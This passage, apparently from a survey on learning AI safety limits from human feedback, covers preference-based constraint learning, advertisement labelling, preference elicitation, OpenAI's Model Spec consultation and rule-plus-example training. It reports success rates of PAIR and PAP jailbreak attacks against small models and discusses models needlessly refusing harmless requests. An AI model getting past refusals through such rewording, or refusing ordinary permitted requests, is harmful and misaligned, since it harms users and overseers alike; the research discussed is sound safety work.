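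The proposed repair is a "dead zone" above the limit. During training, Li and colleagues subtract a positive number, *δ*, from *C* in the prediction for unsafe trips. With *δ* at 1, an unsafe trip needs a learned cost of 3.2 instead of 2.2 before the model predicts the unsafe label with 90% confidence. This raises the learned costs of unsafe trips and therefore the estimated average. As training continues, the method adjusts *δ* to reduce the difference between the share of trips it predicts to be unsafe and the share people label unsafe.

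The table gives the true average costs for three simulated navigation tasks:

| Task | Cap | Standard Bradley–Terry model | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Pushing an object | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Pressing a button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The safer agents earned somewhat less reward. The full method also changes other parts of the training, but setting *δ* to 0 was enough to bring back the underestimate. A *δ* of 0.1 was too small to fix it, and a *δ* of 2 made the agent overcautious.

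Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives the learned costs a heavier tail than the standard model does, but not that the tail has the right weight. A crash that dents a bin and one that breaks somebody's leg can get the same label and both win no comparisons. The method also assumes that people answer without error, which is unlikely when trips are nearly equally safe.

### Preferences from people with different goals

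One colleague may prefer the robot that brings coffee fastest and another the quietest one, while both dislike being hit. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* tries to extract the shared dislike from their preferences without knowing what else each person wanted. It models a person's reward for each step as a personal part plus a shared part, which is −*K* for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one.

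If each trip has *L* steps and each step adds or subtracts at most *M* points of personal reward, two trips can differ by at most 2*LM* in personal reward. When *K* is greater than that, no personal goal can make up for an unsafe step, so everybody prefers every safe trip to every unsafe one. A single reward function learned from unlimited comparisons then also ranks all safe trips above all unsafe ones.

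A designer might add this learned reward to the reward for a new task, but the learned reward also reflects people's personal goals. If most of the answers come from the colleague who wants fast coffee, the robot will hurry even when its new task is to carry soup. The researchers prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the answers, the learned ranking becomes identical to that group's. In their simulations, when one group gave ten times as many answers as the others, the combined reward worked well only for some tasks or led to many violations, depending on the weight given to the learned reward.

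An alternative is to combine behaviours instead of rewards. The learner sorts people's answers into groups that seem to reflect similar goals and learns a way of behaving, or skill, for each group. For a new task, it may only choose and switch between these skills. Since everyone whose preferences shaped the skills disliked unsafe steps, each skill should avoid them. Only the new task's reward guides the choice of skill.

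Two versions of the skill method reduced safety costs to 2% and 3% of the level for an agent that pursued only the task. They earned 92% and 93% as much task reward as an agent that knew the true safety rule. Adding the rewards with equal weight reduced safety costs to 5% and earned 82% as much task reward, measured against the same two agents. On one navigation task, however, one version of the skill method reduced safety costs only to 17%, compared with 10% for adding the rewards.

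The researchers simulated all the preferences. When they reversed some answers at random, safety got worse but task reward hardly changed. A designer who monitored only task reward would therefore not notice that the safety information was unreliable.

The method also assumes that people agree about what is unsafe. If colleagues' limits range from 50 to 90 cm, they will disagree about whether a pass at 70 cm is safe, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it. People may also agree for reasons other than safety. If everyone dislikes the squeak of the robot's wheels on one patch of floor, the learner may avoid that patch as if it were dangerous.

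### Demonstrations first, questions second

A learner that can use both demonstrations and questions has to decide which to collect first. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, recommend starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons. Their method, DemPref, learns rewards rather than constraints. It gives every possible set of reward weights *ω* a probability and starts from

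*b*₀(*ω*) ∝ P(*ω*) × exp(*β* *ω* · ΣΦ(*ξ*)).

P(*ω*) is the probability of *ω* before any evidence, and ΣΦ(*ξ*) is the sum of the features of the demonstrated paths, such as their speed or their distance from other cars. *β* is higher when the demonstrator is more reliable. Each answer to a comparison then updates these probabilities.

Demonstrations are a good starting point because one demonstration can contain much more information than one answer. A choice between two options gives at most 1 bit, which is why the office robot needed eight answers to find a limit that one tight demonstration could show. But demonstrations are imprecise and can miss parts of the task, which comparisons can then test.

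Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields the most information when demonstrations are passive, meaning that the robot cannot influence what people show it. Waiting makes questions more useful because the robot can aim them at whatever the demonstrations left uncertain, but it doesn't make passive demonstrations more useful. If the robot asked first, it would use some questions to learn things that a demonstration would have shown anyway.

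Starting with demonstrations therefore helps when passive demonstrations are reasonably easy to collect and bear on the same limit as the questions. It helps less when people behave differently from how they want a machine to behave. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they do themselves. A car that learned its following distance from such drivers would start with too short an estimate. DemPref's later questions could correct this, because it treats demonstrations as uncertain evidence. A version-space learner would already have ruled out the longer distances, so later questions could not restore them.

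People also have to be able to answer the questions. Bıyık and colleagues describe a car whose passenger is known only to want to merge at some speed between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split the range in half, but the two speeds feel the same. Their method looks for informative questions that the person is likely to be sure about. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 22 and 28 also splits the range at 25, and most passengers would find it much easier. A yes-or-no question about a limit can't be made easier in this way, because it has to be about a distance close to the limit.

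The proof does not cover demonstrations that the robot requests. GP-ACL uses the data it already has to choose the start and goal of each demonstration, so its requests improve as data accumulates, just as questions do. A robot with no data on where an unsafe area lies could watch people first, ask a few quick questions to locate the area roughly, and then ask someone to walk along its edge.

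## Edge cases in setting limits for language models

A language model also needs limits on what it may say and, when it acts as an agent, on what it may do. A case is then a request together with the model's response. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an instructor who wants an assignment in which students attack a simple website that the instructor hosts. A model with the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" would probably refuse to help. A more sensible model would consider whether the site is a controlled teaching environment and whether anyone could easily reuse the code against real systems. Developers cannot rank requests like this on a single measurement, such as distance, so they cannot find the boundary by repeatedly halving a range.

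Passive learning relies on text people have written, past conversations with the model, and labels that companies routinely collect. Text is a poor guide to limits because it includes many scams and threats that nobody has marked as unacceptable, and it omits what people chose not to publish, such as a chemist's recipe for poison. Past conversations show what the model answered, but not whether it should have. Routine labels include such judgments, but mostly on easy cases. The active alternative is to pick a borderline case and ask a person to judge it.

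### Borderline advertisements

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google does this for unsafe advertisements. A language model first receives a description of the forbidden content, such as clickbait, and labels a large set of ads. Fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait, and the model misses many of them at this stage.

The procedure then groups similar ads into clusters, separately for those labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign". Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two. The procedure searches these overlaps for pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to human experts. If there are too many pairs for the experts to review, the procedure favours those that cover more of the range of ads.

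The model is trained further on a random subset of the experts' labels and tested on the rest. This cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is how often two labellers agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Two people who each call a random 95% of ads benign would agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa would be 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

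The experiment compared training on expert labels with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. It used two tasks and two models, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled ads for training | about 400 | about 250 |
| Expert-labelled ads for testing | about 250 | about 150 |
| Kappa between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
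| Kappa between crowd workers and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model after training on crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model after training on expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model after training on crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model after training on expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model did much better with a few hundred expert labels than with 100,000 crowd labels. The smaller model did about equally well with either, and neither model came close to the experts' level of agreement with each other. Krause and Chang report that the experts' kappa must exceed 0.8 for their labels to outperform crowd labels reliably. On the harder task, the larger model did better with expert labels even though the experts' kappa was 0.78, but a team whose experts often disagree may not get the same result.

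The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing borderline ads. The expert set also had better labellers and a higher share of violations, about 40% compared with about 5% in the crowd set. A random sample of 400 ads from the crowd set would have included only about 20 violations, instead of about 160. A fairer test would have the same experts label a random set with the same share of violations.

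The procedure can also miss a whole kind of unsafe ad. If the first model labels every ad of that kind benign, no clickbait cluster overlaps it and no expert sees an example. Cohn and colleagues' single network failed this way when it never found the second triangle. The test ads come from the same selection, so a good score on them would not reveal the gap.

Crowd labels can help a developer decide what to send to experts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, pairs of crowd workers had an average kappa of only 0.47. But an expert who relabelled 120 items agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. A developer could therefore accept unanimous labels and have experts judge the rest.

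### Questions written by a language model

Google's experts judged existing ads. A language model can also make up cases or ask about preferences in general terms. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach, called generative active task elicitation, with GPT-4. The model questioned each participant for up to five minutes, then predicted that person's verdicts on new cases.

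The study had 388 participants and three tasks: predicting which online articles a person would want to read, when they would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they thought a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some participants about edge cases it had invented, asked others yes-or-no questions, and asked others open-ended questions. One edge case was about stealing bread from a large corporation that would hardly notice the loss, to feed a family that could not afford food.

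For comparison, other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. In the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles, one a random set and the other a selection covering different topics. Li and colleagues scored each method by how much it raised the probability GPT-4 assigned to a person's actual verdict.

Questioning beat the written paragraph in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also included speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph on all three tasks, although the study was too small to establish this for the bread task. For articles, GPT-4's questions, especially the open-ended ones, clearly beat both kinds of labelling. For email addresses, only the invented edge cases were significantly better than giving GPT-4 no information about the person.

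Participants also rated mental effort from 1 to 7. They generally found being questioned no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no.

Edge cases can reveal what people leave out of their own rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". A program that followed the written rule would have rejected an address the participant considered valid.

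Li and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4's questions changed people's views. Participants who had answered them gave much the same verdicts as those who had written a paragraph. But *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that models with a built-in moral outlook changed people's moral inclinations, so a model that argues for an answer while asking about it could shift the limit it is meant to learn.

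Later researchers have trained models to ask better questions instead of relying on instructions alone. *TO-GATE* (2025) penalises ineffective questions during training and adds a component that summarises what the user has said. It outperformed earlier methods on standard tests, but a language model played the users. Li and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could imitate people's answers about articles and email addresses but not about stealing bread, so success with simulated users may not carry over to moral limits. The planning tests by Tang and colleagues also showed that newer models still miss important facts.

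Researchers can now use language models to question far more people than Li and colleagues did. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic used a model to interview users from 159 countries in 70 languages. But the interviews were about users' hopes and fears, which give a developer little information about where to set a particular limit.

### Asking the public about contested answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation about the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. OpenAI's researchers chose prompts related to the Spec for which the best response might be a matter of opinion, and each participant reviewed five to 20 of them without reading the Spec itself.

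Each prompt came with four responses. Three represented different realistic opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants ranked the four and explained their choices. They also scored criteria OpenAI had written for judging the responses, and wrote criteria of their own.

A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some may reflect how the model interpreted the Spec, which can be read in more than one way.

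OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model proposed new wording and tested whether rankings based on it matched people's rankings better. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The second method was slower, but the researcher noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher realised that participants would want the model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent.

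Some proposals clarified wording that people had interpreted differently than intended, while others changed a principle. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes for the next version of the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The reviewers also considered dangers that a participant judging a single conversation would not see, such as someone using a permissive rule to manipulate people on a mass scale.

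OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. That question would have been close to an equivalence query, which few people can answer reliably. An easier check would be to show people new conversations in which the old and new wording call for different responses.

Participants in the consultation could not raise a problem that none of the prompts touched on. Dai (2026) argues in *Who is the public?* for evaluating AI through what members of the public report about their own experiences with it. OpenAI says in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it plans to add cases from real use to the difficult prompts it uses to test its models.

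### The reason behind a verdict

A verdict on one case does not show how to decide the next one. In a study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 asked a participant whether it was ethical to steal bread if you could afford it but the shop was closed. The participant said no, because the thief would damage the shop.

A learner that recorded only the "no" might conclude that people who can pay must not steal, and wrongly infer that the participant's objection did not apply to a starving person who smashes a shop window. It could correct the mistake by asking about that case too, but the participant had already given a reason that covers it. Reasons can also be incomplete, since the same participant may object to theft by the rich even when nothing gets broken.

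People often give no reason unless someone presses them for one. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) tried to use explanations to predict people's choices between transplant patients, but only 13 of its 26 participants had explained even one choice. For each of those 13, a language model received the person's past choices and explanations, along with a prediction from a simpler weighted-sum model. The language model was told to follow a confident prediction unless the explanations or a clear pattern pointed to an exception.

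Another approach is to derive verdicts from written rules, so that each comes with a reason. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a language model records attributes of a request and its response, such as whether the topic is sensitive, whether the request seeks operational detail and whether the response is a refusal. Eight rules then convert these attributes into one of five verdicts. For instance, a refusal counts as justified if the request seeks operational detail on a sensitive topic, and as unjustified if the topic is benign. The rules give the wrong verdict if the model gets an attribute wrong, but an auditor can trace the mistake to that attribute.

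A record of reasons is also useful when the limit changes. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the verdict depended on the request. Under the newer policy, it depends on whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For the same request, a general summary may therefore be acceptable while detailed instructions are not. An old "unsafe" label on the request does not show which parts of an answer caused the concern, so people may have to judge the case again.

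### Written rules and examples

A written rule can give the reason that a verdict leaves out, but people may interpret the rule differently in cases near the boundary. Examples can show which interpretation is right. Jin and colleagues compare this with law, where statutes state general rules and precedents show how courts apply them.

Jin and colleagues trained two small open models in three ways, using 500 harmful requests. The first taught the models to give a standard refusal without a reason. The second taught them to reason from long, detailed safety rules before answering, and the third to reason from short rules with illustrative cases. They then tried two known attacks, PAIR and PAP, which reword harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

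| Training | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 19% | 84% | 49% |
| Refusals without reasons | 37% | 9% | 51% | 6% |
| Long rules | 38% | 15% | 80% | 40% |
| Short rules with cases | 30% | 12% | 79% | 31% |

Short rules with cases worked better than long rules in every column. Models trained on refusals without reasons blocked even more attacks in three of the four columns, but they also refused many harmless requests. Training with cases had a smaller effect on harmless requests. The share that the models answered fell from 88.0% to 85.2% for Llama and from 88.8% to 86.6% for Deepthought.

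Jin and colleagues reduced needless refusals by also using reinforcement learning. A model lost a point for complying with a harmful request, gained one for refusing with a reason and got nothing for refusing without one. The training also penalised it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The models then answered 89.1% and 91.2% of harmless requests, slightly more than before any safety training, and the attacks succeeded less often than after training on cases alone.

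Safety and needless refusals usually rise together. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89 between the two across 32 models. It also argues that models make a moral mistake when they help enforce a rule without considering whether the rule is just or applies fairly. A model cannot learn to judge this from refusals alone.

Putting safety rules in a model's instructions instead of its training can make the model less safe. Long rules in the instructions raised the success rate of PAP attacks on Llama-3-8B from 19% to 62%. With short rules and cases, the rate was 56%, so the cases limited the increase but did not prevent it. Deepthought, which reasons before it answers, became safer with either set of instructions. Jin and colleagues suggest that long rules draw a model's attention to the listed hazards and away from others. Long rules can also make a model refuse harmless requests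 that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "eliminate jobs" at a company.

The experiments changed the length of the rules and added cases at the same time, so they cannot separate the two effects. The cases were also general illustrations, not chosen for being close to the boundary.

Examples near the boundary should be more useful than easy ones, because an easy example fits every reading of a rule. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the latest version of the Spec, arguing that many of its new examples have obvious answers and do not show what the Spec requires in difficult cases.

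Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, tested borderline examples with a model that classifies images as safe or unsafe. Several AI models invented scenes near the edge of a written policy, generated pictures of them and judged the results. One picture showed puppies for sale in a vending machine in a cheerful shopping mall. If the AI judges disagreed with each other or with the classifier, the picture went into a pool of 50 disputed examples. Another 350 pictures, chosen without regard to disagreement, formed an ordinary pool.

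For each new image, the classifier received the four most similar examples from one pool, with the AI judges' labels. The test set contained 872 unsafe and 46 safe images, all of which an earlier model had misjudged when it had no policy to follow. The false alarm counts below are calculated from the precision figures Liu and colleagues report.

| What the classifier received | Unsafe images missed | Safe images wrongly flagged |
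|---|---|---|
| No policy or examples | 87.5% | about 11 of 46 |
| Policy only | 41.3% | about 17 of 46 |
| Policy and ordinary examples | 29.7% | about 18 of 46 |
| Policy and disputed examples | 24.5% | about 20 of 46 |

The written policy helped most, and disputed examples helped more than ordinary ones even though the classifier had far fewer to choose from. But each improvement came with more false alarms. Because the test had so few safe images, all of them unusually difficult, it cannot measure how often the classifier would flag ordinary safe images.

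Examples added much less to a policy that Google had already refined many times. On a set of more than 3,000 real advertisements, that policy alone cut the share of missed violations by 56.6 percentage points. Adding disputed examples increased the reduction to 59.4 points, while adding ordinary examples lowered it to 55.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy's maturity may explain this. Earlier revisions may already have changed the rules to account for many borderline cases.
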